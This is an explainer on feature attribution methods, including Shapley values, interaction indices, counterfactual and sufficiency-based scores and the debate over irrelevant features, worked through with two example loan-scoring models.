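The Shapley values are the same because each model treats its nine features alike and the values must add up to 1, but the sets are very different. Under "all nine", changing any one feature changes the output. Under "any one", all nine have to change. Under "at least five", any five features are enough to keep the output at 1, and the output changes only once five features have changed, because fewer than five are then left.

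Other attribution methods give different values for some of these models. The leave-one-out change is 1 for every feature under "all nine", but 0 under the other two. The Banzhaf value is 70/256 under "at least five", but 1/256 under the other two.

Anchors can be shorter than minimal sufficient sets because they allow exceptions. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the inputs used for testing, "all nine" still needs a rule with nine conditions. "At least five" needs only four, because the output is then 1 unless the other five features are all 0, which happens with probability 1/32. "Any one" needs no conditions, since 511 of the 512 possible inputs give an output of 1.

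A full list of minimal sufficient sets can be too long to read. If any ten of a model's 20 features are enough to determine its prediction, and no fewer are, there are 184,756 such sets but only 20 attribution values. The phrase "at least ten of the twenty" is shorter than either list, but such a summary exists only because the features are interchangeable. The list of attribution values is short for every model because it leaves out how the features combine.

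### Two loan models with the same attribution values

The same loss of information can affect a real decision. Suppose another lender uses the formula

score = 10 + 35A + 35B + 6C

and also refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. The applicant again scores 86, and the attribution values are again 35, 35 and 6. This model is additive, so the values are just its coefficients.

| Features present | Original score | Additive score |
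|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| C | 16 | 16 |
| A | 30 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 45 |
| A and C | 36 | 51 |
| B and C | 36 | 51 |
| A and B | 80 | 80 |
| A, B and C | 86 | 86 |

Without the missed payment, the applicant scores 36 in the original model and gets the loan. In the additive model they score 51 and are still refused. To get the loan under the additive model, they have to change two features, and any two are enough. For example, removing the missed payment and the short address history lowers the score to 45. An applicant who sees only the values 35, 35 and 6 can't tell which model scored them.

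A counterfactual shows which changes to the input would change the decision, but not how much each change contributes. Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, therefore give each change a Shapley value, with the counterfactual as the reference. In their example, a credit card applicant would need to be 28 instead of 20 and earn $4,000 instead of $1,200. Together these changes raise the score from 0.2 to 0.95, and salary accounts for 53.3% of the rise. They also chart the score for every combination of changes, which is practical because most counterfactuals involve only a few changes.

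In the additive loan model, the missed payment accounts for 35 of the 41 points in the counterfactual above, or 85%. Both changes are still necessary, even though the other one accounts for only 6 points.

### Interaction values

An interaction value is a number for the effect that two or more features have together beyond their separate effects. For two features, it is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. In the original loan model, the interaction value of low income and the missed payment is

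80 − 30 − 30 + 10 = 30

The applicant's score is then 10, plus 20 for low income, 20 for the missed payment, 6 for the short address history, and an interaction value of 30 for low income and the missed payment together. The additive model gives the three features 35, 35 and 6, with an interaction value of 0, so the interaction value distinguishes the models.

It also correctly predicts the effect of removing a feature. One subtracts the feature's own number and every interaction value that involves it from the prediction. For the original model, removing the missed payment gives 86 − 20 − 30 = 36, which is correct.

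An interaction value is negative when features overlap. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present, each feature gets 1 and the pair gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) found mostly negative interactions in a random forest that predicts house prices, they think because the features are correlated. In a model that classifies film reviews, they found interactions that correspond to grammar. For the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", an interaction that captures the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in the model's output.

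### Splitting a function into single and joint effects

The same procedure works for any number of features. The joint effect of a set S is what remains of the output after subtracting the effects of all the smaller sets inside it. In terms of the value function v, it is

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L)

where the sum runs over every set L contained in S, including the empty set and S itself. Adding up the effects of all the sets gives back the model's prediction exactly.

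*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) uses this split to connect Shapley values with generalized additive models (GAMs). A basic GAM is a sum of functions of any shape, one per feature, so a reader can understand the whole model by looking at one curve per feature. Some GAMs also include joint effects of pairs of features. In the paper's terms, a GAM has order n if none of its effects involves more than n features. The additive loan model has order 1 and the original has order 2.

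They show that the Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the features involved, as it did with the 30 joint points in the original loan model:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ f_ij + ⅓ Σ f_ijk + … + (1/d) f_all

The total doesn't show how much of it came from joint effects.

A complete split can be much longer than a list of sets. Of the three nine-feature models, "all nine" has the simplest split, with a single joint effect of 1. "Any one" has 511 nonzero effects, one for every non-empty set of features, and they alternate between 1 and −1 as the sets get larger. "At least five" has 256, ranging from −35 to 70, even though the model outputs only 0 or 1.

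The split also depends on the reference. The interaction value is 30 when the reference is an applicant with none of the three features. If the reference is a population in which each feature is independently present in half of all applicants, the marginal value function gives 17.5 each to low income and the missed payment, 3 to the short address history and 7.5 to the interaction. If the reference is an applicant with a low income but neither of the other features, the interaction value is 0 because the missed payment gets the whole 50 points.

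Conditional value functions can even produce an interaction in a model that has none. In the earlier example of a model that outputs B and ignores its exact copy D, knowing either feature raises the conditional output from 0.5 to 1, and knowing both doesn't raise it further. B and D therefore get 0.5 each, and their interaction gets −0.5. Marginal value functions avoid this problem. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal Shapley values recover the curves of a GAM without interactions, even when the features are correlated.

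### How the interaction indices differ

Hundreds of joint effects are too many to read, so interaction methods set a maximum order, usually two, and need a rule for handling the effects of larger groups. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that many different sets of values satisfy the four properties behind the Shapley value when those properties are extended to interactions. Each method, or index, therefore adds a further requirement to single out one set.

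All the main indices measure the interaction of features i and j in the presence of some set T of other features,

v(T and i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)

and average it over every possible T. For pairs, they differ in how much weight they give to sets of different sizes:

- The Shapley interaction index, from 1999, gives every size the same total weight. It keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features, so it violates completeness: the loan example would have 35 + 35 + 6 + 30 = 106 points instead of 76. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values correct this by taking the joint effects out of the single values.
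- The Shapley–Taylor index gives each single feature its effect when added alone to the reference. Everything left over goes to the pairs, and smaller sets T get more weight.
- Faith-Shap chooses the single and pair values that best predict the output for every subset of features, using the same weights as KernelSHAP. This gives most weight to sets T of medium size.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap agree if the value function is marginal and the model has no joint effects beyond the maximum order. All three give 20, 20, 6 and 30 for the original loan model.

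The three methods can disagree if the lender adds 12 points for anyone with all three features, which raises the applicant's score to 98. Shapley–Taylor leaves the single values at 20, 20 and 6 and gives 4 of the 12 points to each pair. The other two methods give 6 points to each pair and subtract 2 from each single value. Shapley–Taylor then predicts the correct score for applicants with one feature but is 4 points too high for those with two. The other methods are off by 2 points in both cases.

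The nine-feature models involve much larger groups, and the indices differ more:

| Model | n-Shapley: single, pair | Shapley–Taylor: single, pair | Faith-Shap: single, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine | −7/18, 1/8 | 0, 1/36 | −7/45, 1/15 |
| any one | 11/18, −1/8 | 1, −2/9 | 17/45, −1/15 |
| at least five | 1/9, 0 | 0, 1/36 | 1/9, 0 |

Shapley–Taylor gives the same values to "all nine" and "at least five". The other two give different values to all three models, but they give "at least five" the same values as a model that adds 1/9 for each feature present, so a reader would conclude that the features don't interact. Dhamdhere and colleagues make this objection to the Shapley interaction index, which gives 0 to every pair in a majority vote even though the result depends entirely on how many features are present.

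Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 unit, and every pair loses 0.1 units through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 built into the example. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody can do the task alone, and each pair +0.1, which wrongly suggests that people work better together.

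Faith-Shap is better for predicting the output when many different combinations of features change, and Shapley–Taylor is better for learning what each feature does when it alone changes from the reference. With either method, a value of 0 for a pair of features doesn't rule out interactions among larger groups.

### Finding interactions among many inputs

A text with 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and more than 166 million groups of three. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) offers a general way to estimate the indices above. Methods that go through every possible group are practical only for up to about 20 inputs, so newer methods look for the few interactions that matter.

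Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed a method for finding interactions between a language model's inputs. The method can handle about 1,000 inputs. They show why interactions matter with the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive values to both "never" and "fails", although the positive meaning comes from the combination. SPEX identifies "never fails" as an interaction.

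The method hides selections of words and records how the model's output changes. It chooses the selections using an error-correcting code, a technique that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. Each important group of words leaves a distinctive pattern in the outputs, and the method decodes these patterns to find the groups. Finding groups of up to five words in a 100-word input takes about 20,000 runs of the model, although there are 75 million possible groups of exactly five. The method works only if most interactions between words are close to zero.

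Kang and colleagues evaluated SPEX by hiding random parts of the input and measuring how well its explanations predicted the model's output. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the original loan model, the three Shapley values have an R² of 0.83 over the eight possible applicants, and adding the interaction value raises it to 1. On long inputs, SPEX improved on single-feature methods by up to 20%.

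Kang and colleagues also tested SPEX on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. People had marked the sentences needed for each answer, and SPEX recovered more of these than other interaction methods did, with fewer runs of the model. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the human annotations list items without showing how they combine. The match therefore shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but it is weaker evidence that the model combined them as SPEX reported.

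In another example, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 language model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative values to the two uses of the word "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, and the interaction supports it better than the single values do, but confirming it would require testing other variants of the puzzle.

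The number of runs is a problem for large models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced it about tenfold by using the fact that when a group of words has a strong interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. In 20 examples from two tasks, more than 80% of the groups one word smaller than an important group were also among the most important.

ProxySPEX first runs the language model on a sample of inputs with random words hidden. It then trains a tree ensemble to predict the outputs from which words were hidden, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Trees suit interactions that build on smaller ones because they split on one feature at a time. Its explanations were about 15–25% more faithful than those of a linear model with one coefficient per feature. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the method does worse when large interactions occur without smaller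 ones.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, improve on this with ProxySHAP, which also trains a tree ensemble but calculates the interaction values much faster and can then correct for the difference between the trees and the original model. Across 54 datasets, its error was lower than that of ProxySPEX and of an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions, often by several orders of magnitude. It also works with more than 1,000 features. Many of the models tested were tree ensembles themselves, which could give a tree-based method an advantage, but ProxySHAP also did better on neural networks.

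The correction step helps less as groups get larger. For groups of k features out of n, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1), so with 100 features, moving from pairs to groups of three multiplies the bound by 100. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features.

Interactions can also help with estimating ordinary Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value depends only on the differences between the output for each set of features and the output for all the remaining features. For example, in both loan models, the output for low income alone is 6 points lower than the output for the other two features together (30 against 36, and 45 against 51). All such differences are the same in the two models, so their Shapley values are too. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) ignores the part of the value function that doesn't affect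 these differences, and uses ProxySPEX to select the important interactions in the rest.

### What each added number costs

The number of possible interaction values grows quickly:

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 14 | 91 | 364 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* describes higher orders as giving progressively finer detail, but the detail takes effort to use. With 14 features and all their pairs, someone who wants the effect of removing one feature has to add up 14 numbers, and it would be easier to run the model on the altered input. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both acknowledge that people find interactions harder to interpret than single values and that better visualisations are needed.

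Interactions among more features are also harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on artificial functions with a single known interaction. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but their estimates of a seven-way interaction were imprecise even with a million samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed nonexistent interactions among smaller groups of features.

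An extra number is worth including if it changes the reader's conclusion. In the loan example, including the interaction value of 30 changes the prediction from a refusal to a loan, which is correct. For the "at least five" model, the 36 pair values from Faith-Shap are all 0 and only give the false impression that the features act separately. A reasonable approach is to start with single-feature values, check how well they predict the model's output when several features change, and add the largest interactions only if the predictions are poor.

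Another option is to choose a model that needs fewer numbers to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg compared GAMs without interactions with boosted trees, random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets. The GAMs were fairly accurate, though on the more complex datasets a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier relied heavily on interactions but tended to be less accurate than the GAM.

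### Showing only the largest few

Most charts of attribution values show only the top features, which can leave out most of the score. Suppose 100 features contribute to a prediction, with five adding 4 points each and the other 95 adding 1 point each. A chart of the top five would show only 20 of the 115 points. A bar for "all other features" would help, but it should show positive and negative contributions separately, because large ones could otherwise cancel out.

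A small contribution can also decide the outcome. In the additive loan model, a list of the top two features would leave out the short address history, which contributes 6 points, so the applicant would not learn that removing both it and the missed payment is enough to get the loan.

Ranking features by their individual values can pick the wrong ones when features overlap. Suppose a model adds 10 points if either of two features is present and 4 points for a third. With all three present, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. Removing just one of the first two doesn't change the score, while removing the third lowers it by 4. The first two have an interaction value of −10, which would reveal the overlap.

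Butler and colleagues tested attribution methods on language models by using each method to choose a fixed number of inputs whose removal should change the output most. Removing the inputs that ProxySPEX chose, which accounts for the joint effects of inputs, changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by methods that score each input separately.

Lists of interactions need shortening too. Butler and colleagues found that keeping about 200 of the terms in ProxySPEX's explanations was enough to preserve the explanations' accuracy on film reviews and image captions. That is a tiny fraction of the possible interactions, but still far too many to read for one prediction. A chart of the top five or ten terms would be less accurate than the published scores suggest, so anyone who shows one should measure the R² of the terms displayed.

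## Necessary, sufficient and irrelevant features

The short address history has an attribution value of 6 in both loan models, but it can affect the decision to refuse the applicant only in the additive model. The minimal sufficient sets and minimal change sets show this difference.

For a model that gives the decision f(x) to the input x, the formal definitions are:

- A set of features S is sufficient if f(z) = f(x) for every input z that matches x on all the features in S.
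- A set of features T is a change set if f(z) ≠ f(x) for at least one input z that matches x on all the features outside T.

As before, a set of either kind is minimal if all of its features are needed. A sufficient set must guarantee the decision for every possible input, including inputs that never occur in practice.

### Computing one list from the other

Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every change set. If a sufficient set S and a change set T had no feature in common, altering the features in T would leave all of S at its original values. The decision would then stay the same, so T would not be a change set.

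Conversely, if S shares a feature with every change set, the features outside S cannot form a change set. Altering them never changes the decision, so S is sufficient.

Anyone who has the full list of minimal change sets can therefore work out the minimal sufficient sets without running the model again. The minimal sufficient sets are those that share at least one feature with every minimal change set and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The same procedure gives the minimal change sets from the full list of minimal sufficient sets.

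| Loan model | Minimal change sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| Additive | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |

In the original model, a set must contain both A and B to share a feature with both {A} and {B}. In the additive model, any two features include at least one from each of the three pairs, but A alone is not enough because it is not in {B, C}.

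*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) traces this link to 1980s work on diagnosing faults. The link is useful when one list is easier to compute than the other. For the small decision trees in the paper, a fast algorithm finds all the minimal change sets, and the minimal sufficient sets can be derived from those.

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Every relevant feature also belongs to at least one minimal change set. To see why, suppose C belongs to a minimal sufficient set S. Without C, the rest of S is not sufficient, so some alteration to C and the features outside S changes the decision. Those features therefore contain a minimal change set, which must include C because altering only features outside S cannot change the decision.

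C is therefore irrelevant to the refusal in the original model but relevant in the additive one. Relevance also depends on the threshold. If the original lender refused only applicants who score 82 or more, all three features would be relevant.

### The Shapley value as an average gain in sufficiency

A set of features can nearly guarantee a decision. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines a set's probability of sufficiency as the chance that the model gives the same decision when those features keep their values and the others vary. This probability is the same as an anchor's precision.

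They show that if the model outputs 1 for the decision in question and 0 otherwise, the value function v(S) equals the probability of sufficiency. A feature's Shapley value is then the average increase in that probability when the feature is added to a set of others.

Suppose again that each loan feature is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others. In the original model, the chance of refusal is 1/4 when nothing is known, 1/2 when only one of A and B is known to be present, and 1 when both are. Knowing C never changes this chance. The Shapley values for the decision are therefore 3/8 for A, 3/8 for B and 0 for C. In the additive model, the chance is 1/2 when nothing is known, 3/4 when any one feature is known to be present, and 1 when any two are, so each feature gets 1/6.

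If we explain the decision instead of the score, the two models no longer have the same three attribution values, and C gets 0 only where it is irrelevant.

Watson and colleagues also measure a set's necessity, which is the share of inputs with a given decision that satisfy the set's conditions. In the original model, every refused applicant has both A and B, so the pair's necessity is 1. In the additive model it is 1/2, because two of the four types of refused applicant lack A or B. Their method, LENS, lists the minimal sets that reach a chosen probability of sufficiency and reports the necessity of the whole list. For the additive model, the three pairs together have a necessity of 1.

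Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on 50 cases from a German credit dataset and 25 emails from a spam dataset. For every size from one to nine features, LENS's best set had a higher probability of sufficiency than SHAP's top features. LENS had an advantage because it searched all the subsets for the one that scored highest on this same measure. The result still confirms that the features with the largest attribution values are often not the best ones to hold fixed.

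The full search is practical only for a small number of features. For the spam data, Watson and colleagues reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

### Testing the top-ranked features

Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a prediction. They used two counterfactual searches, DiCE and a version of Wachter's method, and defined the two properties by how often a search succeeds:

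- Necessity is the share of requested counterfactuals that the search finds when it may change only the feature in question.
- Sufficiency is the share it finds when it may change every feature, minus the share it finds when the feature in question has to stay fixed.

For the refused applicant, when only one counterfactual is requested, low income has a necessity of 1 in the original loan model and 0 in the additive model. Its sufficiency is 0 in both models because changing other features can still lead to a loan.

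The tests covered 200 inputs from each of three datasets. Adult-Income and LendingClub have eight features each, and German-Credit has 20. Mothilal and Tan requested between one and eight counterfactuals for each input.

On German-Credit, the necessity of each of the three top-ranked features was at most 50% and often below 30%. Changing only the features outside the top three produced almost all the requested counterfactuals. This comparison is uneven because it changes one feature in the first case and up to 17 in the second. Asking for several counterfactuals also lowers the necessity of features with few possible values, since changing a yes-or-no feature alone can produce only one counterfactual.

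The LendingClub data has a dominant feature, a loan grade that the company assigns partly from credit scores. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but not several.

Sufficiency was close to zero on the other two datasets, and below 20% even for LendingClub's top feature when the search used DiCE. These low figures are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than they seem, because a single feature seldom guarantees a decision, whatever method ranks it. But holding the top three features fixed gave similarly low results, which is better evidence that a short list of top features can leave out much of what determines a prediction.

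Necessity did mostly follow the rankings, with higher-ranked features producing more counterfactuals. One exception was a model with 222 features that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. There, LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. For about 26% of patients, this feature was the severity level the triage nurse assigned.

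### Importance scores from counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also provide importance scores. Mothilal and Tan score each feature by the share of counterfactuals that change it, and average that share over different numbers of requested counterfactuals. For the original loan model, the two nearest counterfactuals give 1/2 each to low income and the missed payment, and 0 to the short address history. For the additive model, the three minimal change sets give each feature 2/3.

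On German-Credit, these scores had little in common with LIME's or SHAP's. When DiCE searched for the counterfactuals, the correlation was below 0.25, and sometimes negative, regardless of how many were requested. For 98% of inputs, the two highest-scoring features were the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant supports, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the search for counterfactuals. For the refused applicant, DiCE's formula preferred a pair of counterfactuals in which each of the three features changes once, so all three score 1/2, including the irrelevant address history. Mothilal and Tan also found that the two counterfactual searches often disagreed, and they recommend using several kinds of explanation together.

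Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, also use failed attempts. They generate 50 altered inputs that change the decision and 50 that do not, then estimate the distribution of each feature's values in each group. The feature's score is 1 minus the overlap of the two distributions, where the overlap is the area under both curves divided by the area under at least one. If the search changes an irrelevant feature equally often in successful and failed attempts, the distributions coincide and the score is 0.

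Comparing one feature at a time can still miss joint effects. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two yes-or-no features are equal, and both are 1 in the input. Among the altered inputs, (1, 1) and (0, 0) keep the output at 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) change it. If the four are equally common, each feature is 1 in half of each group, so both features would score 0, although changing either one alone changes the output.

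### Different decision rules with the same values

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue that attribution values are poorly suited to explaining decisions, even when calculated for the decision itself. In their examples, all three features equal 1 in the input and 0 in the reference, and the decision is 1 if a score reaches 1.

The score in the first example is x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃, which is 22 for the input. For this score, x₃ has the largest Shapley value, 10, while x₁ and x₂ each have 6. But x₃ adds to the score only if x₁ or x₂ is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1, so x₃ has no effect on the decision.

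Calculating the values for the decision corrects this, giving 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then give two other rules with the same three values:

| The decision is 1 if | Values for the decision | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ is 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | {x₁, x₂} |
| x₁ and x₂ are both 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | {x₁}, {x₂} |
| all three are 1, or x₃ is 0 and exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} |

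Under the last rule, changing x₃ alone changes the decision, yet its attribution is 0. It adds 1 in two of the six orders, subtracts 1 in two others and has no effect in the remaining two, so its effects cancel out.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same thing with real data. They trained a logistic regression model on a sample of 71,938 loans from LendingClub and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and annual income change. SHAP gave each a value of 0.5 for the decision, and changing either to its average was enough to get the loan. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would have had to change both, but SHAP still gave each feature 0.5.

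When they allowed all 12 features to change, this applicant and another had the same most important features according to SHAP. One applicant had 15 minimal change sets and the other had six, with only one set in common.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues blame the averaging, since an average over many orders need not describe any particular change that someone could make. They add that the designers of these methods never meant them to explain decisions. Their examples are a convincing objection to lists with one number per feature, but not to Shapley-based explanations in general. The interaction value of x₁ and x₂ would distinguish the three rules, because it is −1 under the first, 1 under the second and −2 under the third.

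### The dispute over irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values give misleading information about feature importance, because an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero value and a relevant one can get 0.

One model in their paper outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee that output, and x₃ is irrelevant because it matters only when x₁ = 0. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −0.25, −0.375 and +0.125. The irrelevant feature x₃ therefore gets a value one third as large as that of x₂, ignoring sign.

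*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value or ties for it.

Létoffé and colleagues illustrate the problem with two features. The model outputs 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. The input being explained is (1, 1), and all four combinations of feature values are equally common.

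| Features known | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it raises the average by 0.25, and if it comes second, it lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Yet x₁ = 1 guarantees the output on its own, and changing x₂ alone has no effect.

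The value of exactly 0 depends on carefully chosen numbers, but the ranking does not. If the model output 1.4 instead of 3/2, the relevant feature would get about 0.04 and the irrelevant one about 0.24. Létoffé and colleagues report similar results for models whose inputs and outputs vary continuously.

### The corrected score

Their remedy keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function with v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only in the orders where adding it completes a sufficient set.

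Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, compare this to measuring voting power, for which Shapley values have been used since 1954. A voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

| Model and input | Shapley values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature model, (1, 1) | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0 |
| Original loan model, refusal | 3/8, 3/8, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
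| Additive loan model, refusal | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

An irrelevant feature always scores 0 because adding it never completes a sufficient set, while a relevant feature always scores above 0 because it completes at least one. The score also works when the outputs are categories with no numerical order, which can't be meaningfully averaged.

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient can be very slow for a complex model, so the group's software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. It counts a set as sufficient if every input in the sample that matches the case on those features has the same output as the case. The guarantee covers only the sample. If nobody else in the sample has the applicant's exact income, income alone counts as sufficient, unless the user has chosen to treat similar incomes as equal. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not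 fully reflect the model when the sample is poor.

The comparison of nuSHAP with SHAP used 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets, plus 20 images of handwritten digits. The models included logistic regression, decision trees, boosted trees and a neural network, and nuSHAP used the same sampled inputs as SHAP. A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the two methods' top five features agreed, with most weight on the first three.

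In the same experiment, average agreement between the two tools was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, about 0.7 on an artificial dataset with six features, between 0.3 and 0.4 on income data, and 0 on the images. Létoffé and colleagues, who report the experiment, conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for some of the data. The 0.84 is weak evidence of agreement, though, because rankings of four flower measurements agree fairly often by chance. The larger datasets show that the choice of value function matters a great deal in practice.

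### Two different questions

SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the average output among the features, while the corrected score divides credit for guaranteeing the decision. A disagreement between them therefore does not show that SHAP is wrong.

In the two-feature model, the SHAP values must sum to 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Each value is a feature's average contribution over comparisons with the four possible inputs. Compared with (0, 0), x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 1. Compared with (0, 1), x₁ gets −0.5 and x₂ gets 0. The other two comparisons give 0 to both features. The positive and negative contributions of x₁ cancel, so its average is correctly 0, but this does not mean that x₁ has no effect on the output.

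*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), another paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, considers the objection that the two kinds of importance may be unrelated. It replies that a value of 0 for a feature of the greatest importance would mislead people whatever the value was taken to mean, and that earlier work had made strong claims for Shapley values. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a 0 as proof that a feature does not matter. The properties behind the Shapley value guarantee that a feature gets 0 if it never changes the value function, but they do not guarantee the converse.

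Létoffé and colleagues call Shapley values "misleading" whenever an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value or a relevant feature gets 0. By that definition, any method that measures something other than relevance can be misleading. They also say that the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP need reassessment. Reassessment seems justified where a publication used SHAP to claim that a feature could or could not change a decision, but not where it used SHAP to describe differences from an average prediction.

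An irrelevant feature can still be worth knowing about. An applicant to the original lender who has a recent missed payment but neither of the other two features scores 30 and gets the loan. The absence of a low income guarantees this, so the missed payment is irrelevant and has a corrected score of 0. With the half-and-half population, its Shapley value for refusal is +1/8, while the absence of a low income gets −3/8. Unlike the corrected score, the positive Shapley value shows that the missed payment counts against the applicant, who would be refused if their income fell.

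### What the corrected score leaves out

Corrected scores are never negative, because adding a feature to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient. They therefore cannot show that one feature favoured a decision and another opposed it.

They also do not depend on the size of an effect. In the two-feature model, replacing 3/2 with 1,000 would leave them at 1 and 0. Suppose the original lender wants to explain the risk score of 86 instead of the refusal. Changing any feature changes the score, so only all three together guarantee a score of 86, and each gets 1/3. Low income and the short address history get the same value, although removing low income lowers the score by 50 points and removing the short address history lowers it by 6.

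For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues let the user set a tolerance below which a change does not count. With a tolerance of 10 points, low income and the missed payment are enough to keep the score close to 86, and the corrected scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Changing the tolerance can change whether a feature counts as relevant.

The corrected score also doesn't solve the problem that Fernández-Loría and colleagues raised. It gives two features 1/2 each both when either one alone is enough for the decision and when both are necessary.

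Marques-Silva's group has since acknowledged that treating every insufficient set alike is too coarse. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) propose a score that gives these sets partial credit. Its value function counts the altered inputs that would change the decision but are ruled out by holding the set fixed.

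In their example, every pair of the three features is a minimal change set, as in the additive loan model, so each feature's corrected score is 1/3. But the pairs differ in how many altered inputs change the decision: one for the first and second features, four for the first and third, and two for the second and third. The Shapley formula splits each count equally between the two features in the pair. The three features therefore get 2.5, 1.5 and 3 of the seven altered inputs, so the third ranks highest.

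These counts depend partly on how many values each feature can take. In the example, the first and third features have three possible values and the second has two. Dividing a feature such as income into finer bands could therefore raise its score even if the model's decisions stayed the same.

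## What the explanation reveals about the model's behaviour

Two loan models that make different decisions can have the same attribution values of 35, 35 and 6. With continuous features, attribution values can leave much more of a model's behaviour undetermined. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to do better than guessing on questions about how the output responds to small changes in the input.

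### Choosing between two possible behaviours

Suppose a lender's risk score also depends on the size of the loan. An applicant has asked for £10,000 and wants to know whether asking for slightly less would raise or lower the score. The applicant has to decide from the attribution values alone, perhaps using the rule "a positive value means asking for less lowers the score".

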